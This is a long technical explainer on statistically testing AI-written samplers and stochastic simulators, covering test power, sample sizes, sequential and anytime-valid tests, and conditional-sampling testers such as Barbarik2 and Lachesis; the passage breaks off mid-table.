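# Testing AI-written code whose correct output is a probability distribution

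## What correct means for code with random output

Some programs should give a different answer each time they run, such as one that shuffles the deck for an online card game or one that simulates how an infection might spread through a town. Such a program is correct when its answers occur with the right probabilities. This makes it awkward to test, because every answer can look fine on its own even when the probabilities are wrong, so a test has to examine many runs together.

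Here is a shuffle in Python:

```python
def shuffle(a):
    n = len(a)
    for i in range(n):
        j = random.randrange(0, n)
        a[i], a[j] = a[j], a[i]
```

The code goes through the list and swaps each item with one picked at random. It runs and returns the same items in a new order, but it is wrong. The `0` should be an `i`, so that each item swaps only with itself or a later item. With that correction, each of the six possible orders of three cards has probability 1/6. The faulty version picks one of three positions three times, which makes 27 equally likely sequences of picks. Because 27 is not divisible by six, the six orders cannot be equally likely. The orders 132, 213 and 231 each arise from five sequences (18.5%), and the other three each arise from four (14.8%).

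Both versions of the function can return 2, 3, 1, as well as every other order. Reading twenty outputs gives a person almost no more evidence about which version produced them than reading one.

Scientists nonetheless mention running AI-written code more often than any other check on it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 researchers' accounts of one task each, collected in summer 2025. About 12% of the tasks were mathematical or scientific computing, including simulations, and 11% were statistical analysis. About 53% of the accounts mention running the code, 3% a test suite and 2% a colleague's review. Most of the researchers were using a chatbot. AI agents, language models that write, run and revise code by themselves, have since taken on more of the work. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich,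 2026) describes them as increasingly proficient in every step of empirical research. *AutoStan* (2026) presents an agent that improves statistical models on its own, and offers it even to people who do not read the modelling language fluently. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) points out that an agent can write thousands of lines in minutes, while a person can take days or weeks to check them. A research conclusion can therefore rest on a sampler that nobody has examined closely.

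### Samplers, simulators and seeds

A *sampler* is a program meant to draw random values from a stated distribution, like the shuffle. A *stochastic simulator* imitates a random process, such as an epidemic or a queue, so its outputs vary between runs. The *target distribution* is the distribution the outputs should follow, and the *specification* is the statement of that target that a tester checks the code against. The shuffle's specification is that all orders are equally likely. A simulator's specification may consist only of rules for each step, and perhaps nobody has worked out the distribution that follows from them.

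A person can work out the correct probability of each output for a very small simulator. *ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) uses a random walk that starts at 0 and moves one place left or right on each toss of a fair coin. After two steps it is at −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A run that returns 0 fits this distribution, but a broken program that always returns 0 would give the same result. A single output can expose an error only if the correct distribution rules that output out. An output of 1 would do so here, because the walk cannot be at 1 after two steps.

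The randomness usually comes from a *pseudorandom generator*, a procedure that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

Asking a language model to pick a random number itself, without using code, is a separate problem with its own failures. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to act as a guard who inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability. An attacker who has studied the guard's pattern succeeds 75% of the time if the guard chooses evenly, but between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the models, because each model neglected at least one server. When Gemini models were allowed to write and run Python instead, they made an ordinary call to the library's generator, but the answers were still not random, probably because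 the execution environment set the same seed at every call. Gemini-3.0-Pro sampled properly once the instructions told it to seed the generator from the clock. The randomness then comes from the generator, so the result can be tested like any other sampler.

### Posteriors and Markov chains

Many samplers in research serve Bayesian statistics, which describes unknown quantities by probabilities. Take a bag in which nine coins in ten are fair and one in ten has heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin and tosses it three times, and it lands heads each time. The *prior* is what held before the tosses: a 10% chance of a two-headed coin. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data under each possibility, 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one. Together they give the *posterior*, the distribution of the unknown once the data are in. The chance of a two-headed coin is now

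0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/8) ≈ 0.47.

In symbols, with θ for the unknowns and y for the data, p(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y | θ) / p(y). The denominator adds up every possible value of θ. With two kinds of coin that is trivial, but with fifty unknown quantities it is usually an integral that nobody can solve exactly, so programs draw values from the posterior instead of writing it down. A *probabilistic program* is code that states the prior and the likelihood and leaves this computation to a general method. (Some computer scientists, Christensen and colleagues among them, use the name for any program that makes random choices.)

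The general method is often *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a chain of random steps in which each step depends only on the current position. The best-known form is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a new position and then accepts or rejects it. With a symmetric proposal, it always accepts a more probable position, and it accepts one that is half as probable half the time. This rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the troublesome denominator cancels. The rule also leaves the target distribution unchanged, which means that if the first draw follows the target, so does every later one (*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*, 2024). From any other starting point, the draws approach the target under mild assumptions, but only in the limit. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes that it is often hard to tell whether a real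 chain has come close enough.

Successive draws from a chain tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 of them usually carry less information than 10,000 independent ones. The *effective sample size* measures this loss. According to the documentation for Stan, a widely used language for probabilistic programs, it replaces the number of independent draws in the central limit theorem when calculating how far an average is likely to be from the true value. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step, then 10,000 draws estimate an average about as precisely as 530 independent ones.

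### What a statistical test measures

A test of a sampler starts from a *null hypothesis*, here the assumption that the program draws from its target distribution. Suppose a tester shuffles three cards 1,000 times and counts how often the result is 132, 213 or 231. A correct shuffle gives one of these half the time, so the count should be near 500. If the count is 540, the *p-value* is the probability that a correct program would land at least that far from 500, which is about 0.012. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the program is correct. A *goodness-of-fit test* checks whether a set of draws could have come from a stated distribution. Gu and colleagues ran one on numbers that Gemini-3.0-Pro had produced, without using code, as draws from a standard bell curve. The p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁴², which is too small for chance to be a plausible explanation.

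The tester decides in advance which counts mean rejection. If these are 468 or fewer and 532 or more, a correct shuffle fails about 4.6% of the time, which is the test's *false-alarm rate*. The faulty shuffle produces one of the three orders with probability 5/9, so its count tends to fall near 556. It fails about 94% of the time, which is the test's *power* against this error. With only 100 shuffles and a similar false-alarm rate, the power drops to about 16%, and the faulty shuffle usually passes. Even these power figures are optimistic, because the test counts exactly the three orders that the fault favours, and a tester who did not already know the fault would have to guess them.

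*Total variation distance* measures the size of the error, regardless of the test used. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the two shuffles, that event is again "132, 213 or 231", and the distance is 5/9 − 1/2, or about 0.056. The fault therefore changes the probability of any event in a single three-card shuffle by at most about 5.6 percentage points.

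### Why ordinary tests pass wrong code

A unit test calls one piece of code and compares the answer with an expected one. Programmers commonly apply this to random code by fixing the seed. The faulty shuffle then returns the same order on every run, and if the expected order was copied from an earlier run, the test passes until someone changes the program. The test checks reproducibility but not the distribution, and it would probably fail if someone corrected the `0` to an `i`.

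Taking the expected answer from a trusted program does not help. *Grading and Clustering Student Programs That Produce Probabilistic Output*, by Kim, Geathers and Piech, considers an exercise in which a program chooses one of two bell curves with equal probability, then draws from it. The paper lists several correct Python solutions that differ in the packages they use or the order of their random calls. They therefore consume the generator's sequence differently and behave differently under the same seed, so a seeded comparison would fail correct programs. An AI agent could also write the calls in a different order.

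Fixed seeds are still common. In *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022) found 461 tests that fail without them, across 114 machine-learning projects. They regard the seed as a workaround. It prevents occasional test failures, but it can hide an error that only a different sequence of random numbers would trigger. A seed is worth recording, though, because it lets a programmer replay a failure exactly.

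The other habit is to leave the seed free and accept any result within a range. Suppose a test runs the faulty shuffle 10,000 times and passes if each order appears between 10% and 25% of the time. The true frequencies are 14.8% and 18.5%, so the faulty shuffle almost always passes. Real tests have this weakness too. *Balancing effectiveness and flakiness of non-deterministic machine learning tests* (Xia, 2024) examined 87 tests from 22 projects and judged the bounds of 23 to be looser than necessary. Developers widen the bounds to keep correct code from failing, which lowers the false-alarm rate but also reduces the test's power, which they never measure.

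Barnes notes that unit tests do not prove that incorrect code would fail them, and recommends breaking the code on purpose to see whether any test fails. Such a *planted error* gives a direct estimate of the tests' power to detect errors, but only errors like the planted one.

### Wrong code, wrong model, unfinished chain

An *implementation error*, like the one in the shuffle, makes the code's output distribution differ from its specification. *Testing MCMC code* (Grosse and Duvenaud, 2014) gives a subtler example, in a program that sorts data points into clusters and estimates how widely each cluster spreads. Changing the factor that multiplies a sum of squared distances from 0.5 to 0.51 makes the estimated variance within clusters about 2% too large, which a user might never notice from the program's predictions. Tests for this kind of error have to compare the code with what it should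 compute. Good results on real data are weak evidence that the code is correct, because methods built to cope with noise can also work well despite a mistake in the mathematics.

*Misspecification* is a fault in the chosen model, which the code may implement correctly. A Poisson distribution, the usual first choice for counts, has a variance equal to its mean. If a clinic sees ten patients a day on average with a variance of forty, the model needs a distribution with more spread, such as a negative binomial. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) observes that the two can differ by a single token in code. It found that a fair share of the runnable models that language models wrote from neutral descriptions did not suit the data, and unit tests flagged none of them. Detecting this fault requires checking the model against the real data. According to *Bayesian Workflow*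 (2020), a model that fails on data simulated from itself has no hope of working on real data, but it may still give senseless answers on real data even if it passes that test.

With *slow mixing*, the code and the model can both be right, but the chain has not explored the target in the time it had. Vehtari et al. (2020) trace this to targets with several separate peaks, or to sharply curved regions where the chain's steps are too large for it to accept any. For example, a target might have two equal bell-shaped humps of standard deviation 1, centred at −10 and 10, while the chain's steps are about one unit long. Halfway between the humps, the density is less than 10⁻²¹ of its value at the peaks. A chain that starts on the left will in practice stay there and give an average near −10, when the true average is 0. Rereading the code would not reveal the problem, but a second chain started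 on the right would reveal it immediately.

Good mixing is weak evidence that the code is correct. Grosse and Duvenaud stress that a mathematically correct algorithm can get stuck and that an incorrect one can often come close to a good solution. A chain whose code has 0.51 in place of 0.5 can mix well and still converge to a slightly wrong distribution.

The literature does not always label problems according to these distinctions. Xu and colleagues use "misspecification" for a case in which the model is sound but is written in a form that creates a narrow funnel the sampler cannot enter. The problem is slow mixing, and rewriting the same model in different variables fixes it. An overseer who mistook it for a wrong model might have the agent replace a correct distribution.

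## How many runs a test needs

A test needs more draws to detect smaller errors. For a test that compares a single average with its correct value, a short calculation gives the number of draws needed.

### Testing one number

Suppose the test averages some quantity over n independent draws, and the quantity has standard deviation σ in a single draw. The average then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, known as its *standard error*. With many draws the average nearly follows a bell curve, so a correct program lands more than 2.58 standard errors from the right value 1% of the time. A test that rejects beyond that distance has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Now suppose that a mistake in the code raises the true average by d. In 90% of tests, the observed average will be no more than 1.28 standard errors below this new value. The test therefore has 90% power if d is as long as 2.58 + 1.28 standard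 errors, which means that

n = (2.58 + 1.28)² σ² / d² ≈ 14.9 σ² / d².

Take a program that should draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, but whose variance is 1.02. The quantity to average is the square of each draw, because its mean is the variance. For a correct sampler the squares themselves have a variance of 2, so σ² = 2 and d = 0.02. The test needs 14.9 × 2 / 0.0004, or about 74,000 draws. Other cases follow from the same formula:

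| Error in the variance | Draws at a false-alarm rate of 1% | Draws at a rate of 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| 2% | 74,000 | 162,000 |
| 1% | 298,000 | 650,000 |

Halving the error d quadruples the number of runs needed, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of d. The false-alarm rate affects only the 2.58, which becomes 4.42 at a rate of 1 in 100,000. Cutting false alarms a thousandfold therefore little more than doubles the number of runs.

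A test of the mean cannot reliably detect this error, because the faulty draws still centre on 0. Their slightly wider spread raises the test's rejection rate from 1% to only about 1.08%, however many draws it uses.

These figures assume independent draws. In a Markov chain, the effective sample size for the squared draws has to reach 74,000. If neighbouring draws in a normal chain have a correlation of 0.9, their squares have a correlation of 0.81, and the test needs about 700,000 steps. The time per draw also matters. A laptop produces 74,000 normal draws in a fraction of a second, but an epidemic simulator that takes a minute per run would need 51 days.

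One large test detects small errors more reliably than several small tests that share the same number of draws. Chalmers' *hughes statistical properties*, a set of slides about the testing tool QuickCheck, rates ten tests of 1,000 samples far below one test of 10,000. In the variance example, ten tests of 7,400 draws each, with thresholds strict enough to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, find the 2% error less than 20% of the time, while one test of 74,000 draws finds it 90% of the time.

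### Comparing whole distributions

The variance test works only if the tester guesses that the variance might be wrong. A comparison of *cumulative distribution functions* needs no such guess. This function gives, for each value x, the probability that a draw is at most x. The tester plots the fraction of actual draws at or below each x and looks for the largest gap between the two curves. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how wide that gap can be for a correct sampler. For n independent draws and any t above 0,

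P(largest gap > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the false-alarm rate α and solving for n gives the sample size, n = ln(2/α) / (2t²). *SAVER* (2024) uses this formula to verify neural networks by sampling. Estimating the whole curve to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 draws, whatever the distribution. Solving for t instead shows that the test should reject when the gap exceeds √(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

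This generality requires more draws. When a normal sampler's variance is 2% too large, the true gap is only 0.0024 at its widest. The inequality guarantees 90% power at a 1% false-alarm rate with about 1.4 million draws, 19 times as many as the variance test needs. Test suites for real software use far fewer. OpenDP, a library for differential privacy, has a gap test with a fixed threshold that a correct sampler should exceed once in a million tests. The threshold is meant for 1,000 draws, and the inequality gives a value of about 0.085 for that many. A normal sampler's variance would have to be about twice the correct value for the true gap to be that wide.

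The inequality covers only events of the form "at most x". *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) uses it for privacy audits that also check only threshold events, and notes that if these are the wrong events to check, the audit may lose power but does not raise extra false alarms. A test can lose nearly all its power this way. *On Exact Sampling in the Two-Variable Fragment of First-Order Logic* (2023) presents a sampler for structures that satisfy a logical formula. To test whether the sampler made all structures equally likely, the paper numbered them and compared the cumulative distribution of the numbers with the correct one, and the sampler passed. But if there were a million structures, with every even-numbered one 20% more likely than it should be and every odd-numbered one 20% less likely, the errors would cancel from each number to the next. The largest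 gap between the cumulative distributions would be 0.0000002, although the total variation distance would be 0.1.

### Many possible outcomes

A test that can catch an error however it is spread across the possible outcomes needs more draws as the number of outcomes grows. If the target gives k outcomes equal probability, the test needs on the order of √k/ε² draws to detect a total variation distance of ε. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (2021) credits this result to Paninski. *Instance-Optimal Uniformity Testing and Tracking* (Blanc, Canonne and Waingarten, 2025) reports that Paninski's algorithm was right but the analysis had a flaw, and that later proofs established the result.

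The square root comes from counting matching pairs of draws, as in the birthday problem. A sample of m draws contains about m²/2 pairs, and if all k outcomes are equally likely, each pair matches with probability 1/k. If half the outcomes are instead 20% too likely and the other half 20% too unlikely, so that ε = 0.1, the probability of a match rises to 1.04/k. With a million outcomes, it takes about 136,000 draws to detect that 4% rise with 90% power at a 1% false-alarm rate. Around 87% of the outcomes never appear in such a sample, so the tester cannot check them one by one but can still detect the error by counting matches. In general, the probability of a match rises by a fraction 4ε², while the number of matches varies randomly by a fraction of about √(2k)/m. The rise is therefore detectable once m is some multiple of √k/ε².

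A tester who knew which half was too likely could count the draws that fell in it. This would take only 367 draws, because it is the same as telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. Detecting a bias of ε in a coin takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, regardless of k. The factor √k comes from not knowing where the error is.

A program that returns 100 random bits has k = 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, so √k is about 10¹⁵. Ignoring constant factors, detecting a distance of 0.1 takes about 10¹⁷ draws, or roughly 3,600 years at a million draws a second. A shuffle of 52 cards needs far more draws, because √k is about 10³⁴. Testing every aspect of such a program from its outputs alone is therefore infeasible. If the tester can also make the sampler draw from chosen subsets of the outcomes, the factor √k disappears, as *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012)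 proves for equally likely outcomes.

In practice, testers choose particular features to check and hope that the error affects one of them. For example, a program that should return 100 independent fair bits might draw the first 99 correctly but set the last so that the number of ones is always even. Each bit is still fair, and any 99 of them are independent, so a test that examines 99 or fewer bits at a time will never find the error. Yet the program can produce only half of the possible outcomes, and its total variation distance from the correct distribution is 0.5. A test that counts the ones in each output can find the error in seven runs, because a correct program would return seven even counts in a row less than 1% of the time.

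### Accepting a sampler that is nearly right

Real samplers work with numbers of finite precision, so their distributions are almost never exactly right. A test of exact equality promises to pass only a perfect program, and with enough draws it will reject one whose error is harmless. It would be more useful to accept every program with an error below ε₁ and reject every program with an error above ε₂. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out what this costs for k outcomes. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of draws is

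√k/ε₂² + (k / log k) × max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²).

If ε₁ is zero, only the first term remains. If ε₁ is half of ε₂, the second term dominates for large k, and the number of runs grows as k/log k, as Valiant and Valiant had already shown. For a million outcomes and a test that accepts errors up to 0.05 and rejects them from 0.1, the first term is 100,000 and the second is about 1.8 million, ignoring constant factors. For 100 random bits, k/log k is about 10²⁸, compared with 10¹⁵ for √k.

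Counting matches helps explain the jump. Suppose one outcome in a million gains an extra probability of 0.01 and all the others become slightly less likely. The distance is 0.01, but matching pairs become about a hundred times as common. The evenly spread error of 0.1 makes them only 4% more common. A test that rejected whenever matches were too frequent would fail the better program and might pass the worse one. To separate them reliably, a tester needs to know much more about how probability is spread over the outcomes, which takes almost as many draws as there are outcomes.

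Tolerating rounding errors does not usually require these extra draws. Canonne and colleagues found that a test can tolerate an error up to the smaller of 1/√k and ε₂/k^(1/4) without needing more draws, again up to constants. For a million outcomes and ε₂ = 0.1, that is about 0.001, far above the rounding error of ordinary arithmetic. A test needs many more draws when a sampler is approximate by design and the acceptable error is close to the unacceptable one.

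### Rare events and untested inputs

If an event has probability p in each run, the probability of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a test needs about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an event that should happen once in a million runs. Conversely, if a failure has not appeared in n runs, its probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

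A faulty standard normal sampler might never return a value above 5 or below −5. A correct sampler does so about six times in ten million draws, so a tester needs about five million draws before the absence of such values suggests a fault. The fault hardly changes the variance, and the total variation distance is below one in a million, so nearly every general test will pass the program. But the fault would ruin an estimate of how often floods rise above a dam, if those floods correspond to values above 5. Measuring the probability of a rare event takes more runs than seeing it once. It takes roughly 20 million runs to distinguish an event of probability one in a million from one twice as likely, at a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power.

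More draws do not help if the error is in code that the test never runs. For example, a Poisson sampler may use one algorithm for small means and another for large ones, so a billion draws with a mean of 3 cannot reveal a wrong constant in the algorithm for large means. The slides on QuickCheck recommend varying the inputs as well as the samples. Their example is a function that chooses among options according to given weights, tested with randomly generated weights. If a fault affects one input in a thousand, about 3,000 random inputs have a 95% chance of including an affected one, but each input needs a sample large enough to reveal the error. Random testing has practically no chance of finding a fault triggered by a single 64-bit value, so someone has to examine the code.

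### Output that only looks random

Sometimes no practical test of the outputs can detect even a very large difference between two distributions. For example, a cryptographic generator can expand a 256-bit seed into a million bits. Its output can take at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible values, so its total variation distance from true randomness is almost 1, the maximum. If the generator is as strong as its designers intend, any test that can detect this difference would take far too long to run.

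For most simulations, it is harmless to use a pseudorandom generator that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. If a simulation gave noticeably different answers with the two, it would itself be such a test. In a card game the generator may not be harmless, because a programmer who kept the seed could predict every deal even if the shuffles passed every practical statistical test. An overseer would have to check where the seed comes from.

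### Drawing more only when a result looks suspicious

Automatic test suites run often, so even modest false-alarm rates are a nuisance. Developers often rerun a failed test and accept the program if it passes the second time. *Reduce the frequency of random variable stream generators test suite failures*, a bug report for the network simulator ns-3, proposes this for tests that fail about 5% of the time, which would lower the rate to about 0.2%. The Tor Project, which develops an anonymity network, calculated that its tests of random samplers would break 1.3% of builds with two trials per test and 0.013% with three.

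Counting a failure only when every repeated run fails also hides errors. If a test catches a fault in half of its runs, three independent runs will all catch it only 12.5% of the time. Tor Project's *Improve our handling of stochastic tests* acknowledges that the lower false-positive rate has made the tests less useful.

Gandy and Scott (2021), in *Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods*, offer a better way to repeat a test. Their procedure takes any test that yields a valid p-value and spends more draws on a program only if its result looks suspicious. With the default settings it works as follows:

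1. Run the test on a first sample. If the test gives several p-values, take the smallest and multiply it by their number.
2. Fail the program if the p-value is at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and pass it if the p-value is above about 0.15. If it lies in between, continue.
3. Draw a new sample four times as large as the first and test again. The program now fails at 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ or below, and the threshold for passing stays near 0.15.
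4. Repeat with new samples of that larger size, up to seven rounds in all. The failure threshold rises about sevenfold each time, until it reaches 0.15 in the last round. A program that has not failed by then passes.

These settings keep the false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. A correct program's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each round leads to another about 15% of the time. The chance of reaching each later round therefore falls about sevenfold while the failure threshold rises about sevenfold, so the chance of a false alarm is the same in each of the seven rounds, 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. This calculation is valid only if each round uses new random numbers rather than reusing a fixed seed.

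The later rounds add about 68.5% to the expected number of draws when the code is correct. Most tests of correct code stop after the first round, and the increase comes from the few that go on to larger samples. In one example, Gandy and Scott tested part of an MCMC sampler that estimates the frequency of a wave in a noisy signal. The first p-value was 0.076, low enough to trigger a second round. The larger sample gave a p-value of 0.56, and the code passed.

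Gandy and Scott compared the sequential procedure with a single test of 10,000 draws, using the largest gap between cumulative distributions as the test statistic and matching the expected number of draws on correct code. For a normal sampler whose standard deviation was 0.95 instead of 1, the single test found the error in 0.7% of trials and the sequential procedure in 89%. With a standard deviation of 0.97, the single test almost never found the error, while the sequential procedure found it in 41% of trials. The sequential procedure detects more errors because it takes more draws when a program keeps giving suspicious results, up to 25 times as many as in the first sample. A 2% error in the variance is a 1% error in the standard deviation, which is smaller than any in these trials and still requires a larger sample or a test aimed at the variance.

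### Tests that can stop at any time

A tester can instead watch the draws as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. This requires an *anytime-valid* test, which keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often the tester looks. An ordinary p-value checked after every draw will eventually fall below 0.01 by chance, even if the program is correct.

Ding, Gandy and Hahn (2016), in *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests*, use an inequality that Robbins published in 1970 and that can also be used to test a sampler. Suppose an event should have probability p₀ and has occurred S times in n draws. The tester calculates the probability of exactly S occurrences in n draws if p₀ is correct, multiplies it by n + 1, and rejects the program if the result is ever 0.01 or less. A correct program has at most a 1% chance of ever being rejected, however many draws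 the tester makes. The faulty three-card shuffle gives one of three particular orders 5/9 of the time instead of half. If the observed share stays at exactly 5/9, the rule rejects the shuffle after about 1,300 draws. A test with a fixed sample size and the same false-alarm rate needs 1,200 draws for 90% power but only about 540 for 50% power, so being able to stop early does not always save draws.

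Blanc and colleagues built a test for k equally likely outcomes that returns either "plausible" or "reject" after each draw. It never confirms that the distribution is exactly correct, because after any finite number of draws some slightly wrong distribution would look the same. The user doesn't have to set a minimum error size, and the test eventually rejects every wrong distribution. The expected number of draws this takes is within logarithmic factors of the best possible for a test that is given the sizes of the unequal probabilities in advance but not which outcomes have them. The test runs in stages, and the maximum number of draws per stage is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to a small factor. It halves the permitted false-alarm rate at each stage so that the total stays within the limit.

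To let a correct program pass, the tester has to specify a tolerable error. *Testing SLO type properties with the confidence sequence method* (2018) applies the method of Ding and colleagues to software that must succeed in at least a stated share of cases, such as 98%. If the true rate is 99.3%, the test can eventually establish that it exceeds 98% and stop. QuickCheck has a similar check, which by default allows a one-in-a-billion chance of error and a tolerance of 0.9. If a coin is required to land heads at least half the time, it passes once the check establishes that the rate exceeds 45%, which is 0.9 times 50%. The run shown in the slides took 6,400 tosses.

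These methods can also calculate the p-value itself. Some tests have no formula for it, so the tester simulates a correct program many times and counts how often its result is at least as extreme as the one observed. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (Stoepker and Castro, 2024) gives an example in which the true p-value is 0.06, the threshold is 0.05, and an estimate from 1,000 simulations falls on the wrong side of the threshold 7.8% of the time. *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* (Gandy, 2018) shows that no fixed number of simulations brings the worst-case chance of this error below 50%, because the true p-value may lie arbitrarily close to the threshold. Gandy's sequential algorithm and a simpler one by Ding and colleagues keep this risk below a chosen limit, but the expected number of simulations grows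 without bound as the p-value approaches the threshold. Stoepker and Castro's method also estimates the p-value, and the estimate is valid whenever the tester stops.

Gandy and Scott's seven-round test is more convenient for a suite that has to finish overnight, because the maximum number of draws is known in advance. An anytime-valid test suits a sampler already in use, where new draws keep arriving and one limit on false alarms can cover the whole time the sampler is in use.

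## Cheaper checks through extra access or an untrusted helper

A general test of a distribution over k outcomes needs a number of draws that grows with √k. A tester can avoid this factor by making the sampler draw from only a few chosen outcomes. A helper who knows the distribution can also reduce the number of draws, but only for some questions. The tester does not need to trust the helper.

### Draws from a chosen set

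*On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2012) studies *conditional sampling*, in which a tester chooses a set of outcomes and receives a draw from that set alone. Outcomes in the set keep their relative probabilities.

The sampler in the earlier example has a million outcomes, half of them 20% too likely and half 20% too unlikely. Each outcome appears only about once in a million ordinary draws, so comparing two of them directly would take many millions of draws. If the tester restricts the sampler to one outcome from each half, the likelier one appears 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8) = 60% of the time, a bias that a few hundred draws can reveal.

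The tester does not know which outcomes are too likely, but half of all random pairs contain one outcome that is too likely and one that is too unlikely. Testing four random pairs with 540 draws each detects the error about 92% of the time, with an overall false-alarm rate of 1%. That takes about 2,200 draws, compared with 136,000 for counting matches among ordinary draws. Testing pairs would take the same number of draws if there were a trillion outcomes.

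Random pairs work badly if the error is concentrated. If a single outcome gains an extra probability of 0.01, a random pair will almost never include it. The remedy is to draw one member of each pair from the sampler's output and the other from the target distribution. The inflated outcome appears in about 1% of these pairs and is about 10,000 times as likely as its partner.

Conditional draws can also measure how wrong a sampler is. *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (2020) uses them to estimate a distribution's distance from uniformity, which takes almost k ordinary draws. Conditional draws help less when the tester has no formula for the target, only an older program to compare with. *A Chasm Between Identity and Equivalence Testing with Conditional Queries* (2014) shows that the number of conditional draws needed to compare two unknown distributions grows with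 the number of possible outputs.

### Barbarik and Barbarik2

Some samplers accept a description of the allowed outcomes as input, which makes conditional sampling easy. A constrained sampler takes a logical formula over yes/no variables and returns a random solution, such as a test input that obeys the rules of a chip's design. A tester can add a rule that only two of the solutions satisfy and run the sampler again.

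Chakraborty and Meel built a tester called Barbarik on this idea in 2019, for samplers that should make all solutions equally likely. It pairs a solution from the sampler with one drawn uniformly, then checks whether the sampler favours either. The number of draws is on the order of 1/(η − 2ε)⁴, where ε is the error to accept and η the error to reject, and does not depend on the number of solutions. Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, extended the method to solutions with unequal weights. Their tester, Barbarik2, worked as follows in their experiments:

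1. Draw 14 solutions from the sampler under test and 14 from a slow but trusted sampler, and pair them up.
2. Calculate from the weights how often each member of a pair should appear when only those two are allowed.
3. Rewrite the formula so that only the two solutions remain. Add new variables that give each solution 4,095 variants, so that the sampler cannot easily recognise the test.
4. Run the sampler on the new formula, and reject it if the solution that it originally produced appears too often. For two solutions of equal weight, these settings work out at about 6,200 runs and a limit of 57.9%.
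5. Accept the sampler if no pair leads to rejection.

A rejection comes with a formula that has only two relevant solutions, so anyone can rerun the sampler on it and check the result.

With these settings, Barbarik2 accepts a sampler with at least 80% probability if every solution's probability is within 10% of the correct value. It rejects with at least 80% probability if the absolute differences between the actual and correct probabilities add up to 1.6 or more, which is a total variation distance of at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Barbarik2 may catch smaller errors, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

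Meel and colleagues used Barbarik2 to test three samplers on 72 formulas. One of them, wUniGen, has a proof that its output is close to the target. It could handle only 35 of the formulas, and Barbarik2 accepted it on all 35, as a sound test should. The other two samplers had no such proof. Barbarik2 rejected wQuicksampler on 68 formulas and accepted it on four. It rejected wSTS on 62, accepted it on seven and ran out of time on three. These results are harder to judge because nobody had worked out the true distributions of those two samplers.

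The bound on the number of draws grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. In practice, Barbarik2 needed far fewer draws. On a formula with a ratio of 28, the bound was 30 million draws, but it accepted wUniGen after about 100,000. When it rejected a sampler, it often needed only a few thousand draws.

The promise to reject depends on *subquery consistency*, the assumption that the sampler favours the two solutions in the same proportion on the rewritten formula as on the original. Meel and colleagues know of no way to test this. A program that solved small problems exactly and large ones badly could pass. An AI agent might write such a program without intending to deceive, because adding a special case for small inputs is a common way to make code faster.

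### Lachesis and samplers of whole numbers

*Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents Lachesis, a tester for samplers whose output can be any whole number, such as a Poisson count. Lachesis restricts the output to an interval.

Many samplers apply a formula to a random number U between 0 and 1. For example, a program can simulate the number of fair-coin tosses needed to get the first head by calculating ln(1 − U)/ln(1/2) and rounding up. The result is 3 or 4 when U is between 0.75 and 0.9375, so a tester who changes the program to draw U only from that range gets samples conditioned on those two outcomes. Common binomial and Poisson samplers also accept or reject each proposed value, but the tester can restrict the proposals in the same way.

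Lachesis uses these draws to estimate the probability of individual values. To estimate the probability of 100, it might start with the whole range and draw 130. It then narrows the range to 70–130, draws again, and continues until only 100 is left. It adds a random fraction to each whole number so that the range can shrink smoothly. If 100 has probability P, the average number of narrowing steps is ln(1/P), or about 14 for a probability of one in a million. Lachesis averages the number of steps over many passes to estimate P, then compares the estimate with the correct probability Q. The average of 1 − Q/P over the program's own draws, with negative values counted as zero, equals the total variation distance.

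To try out Lachesis, Bhattacharyya and colleagues changed constants in a binomial and a Poisson sampler, for example from 1.15 to 13.15 or from 2.53 to 0.53. They ran each version at 50 parameter settings:

| Sampler | Version | Accepted | Rejected | Calls per test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binomial | 1, correct | 49 | 1 | 32,000–51,000 |
| Binomial | 2, altered | 2 | 48 | 32,000–43,000 |
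| Binomial | 3, altered | 0 | 50 | 6.2–22.4 million |
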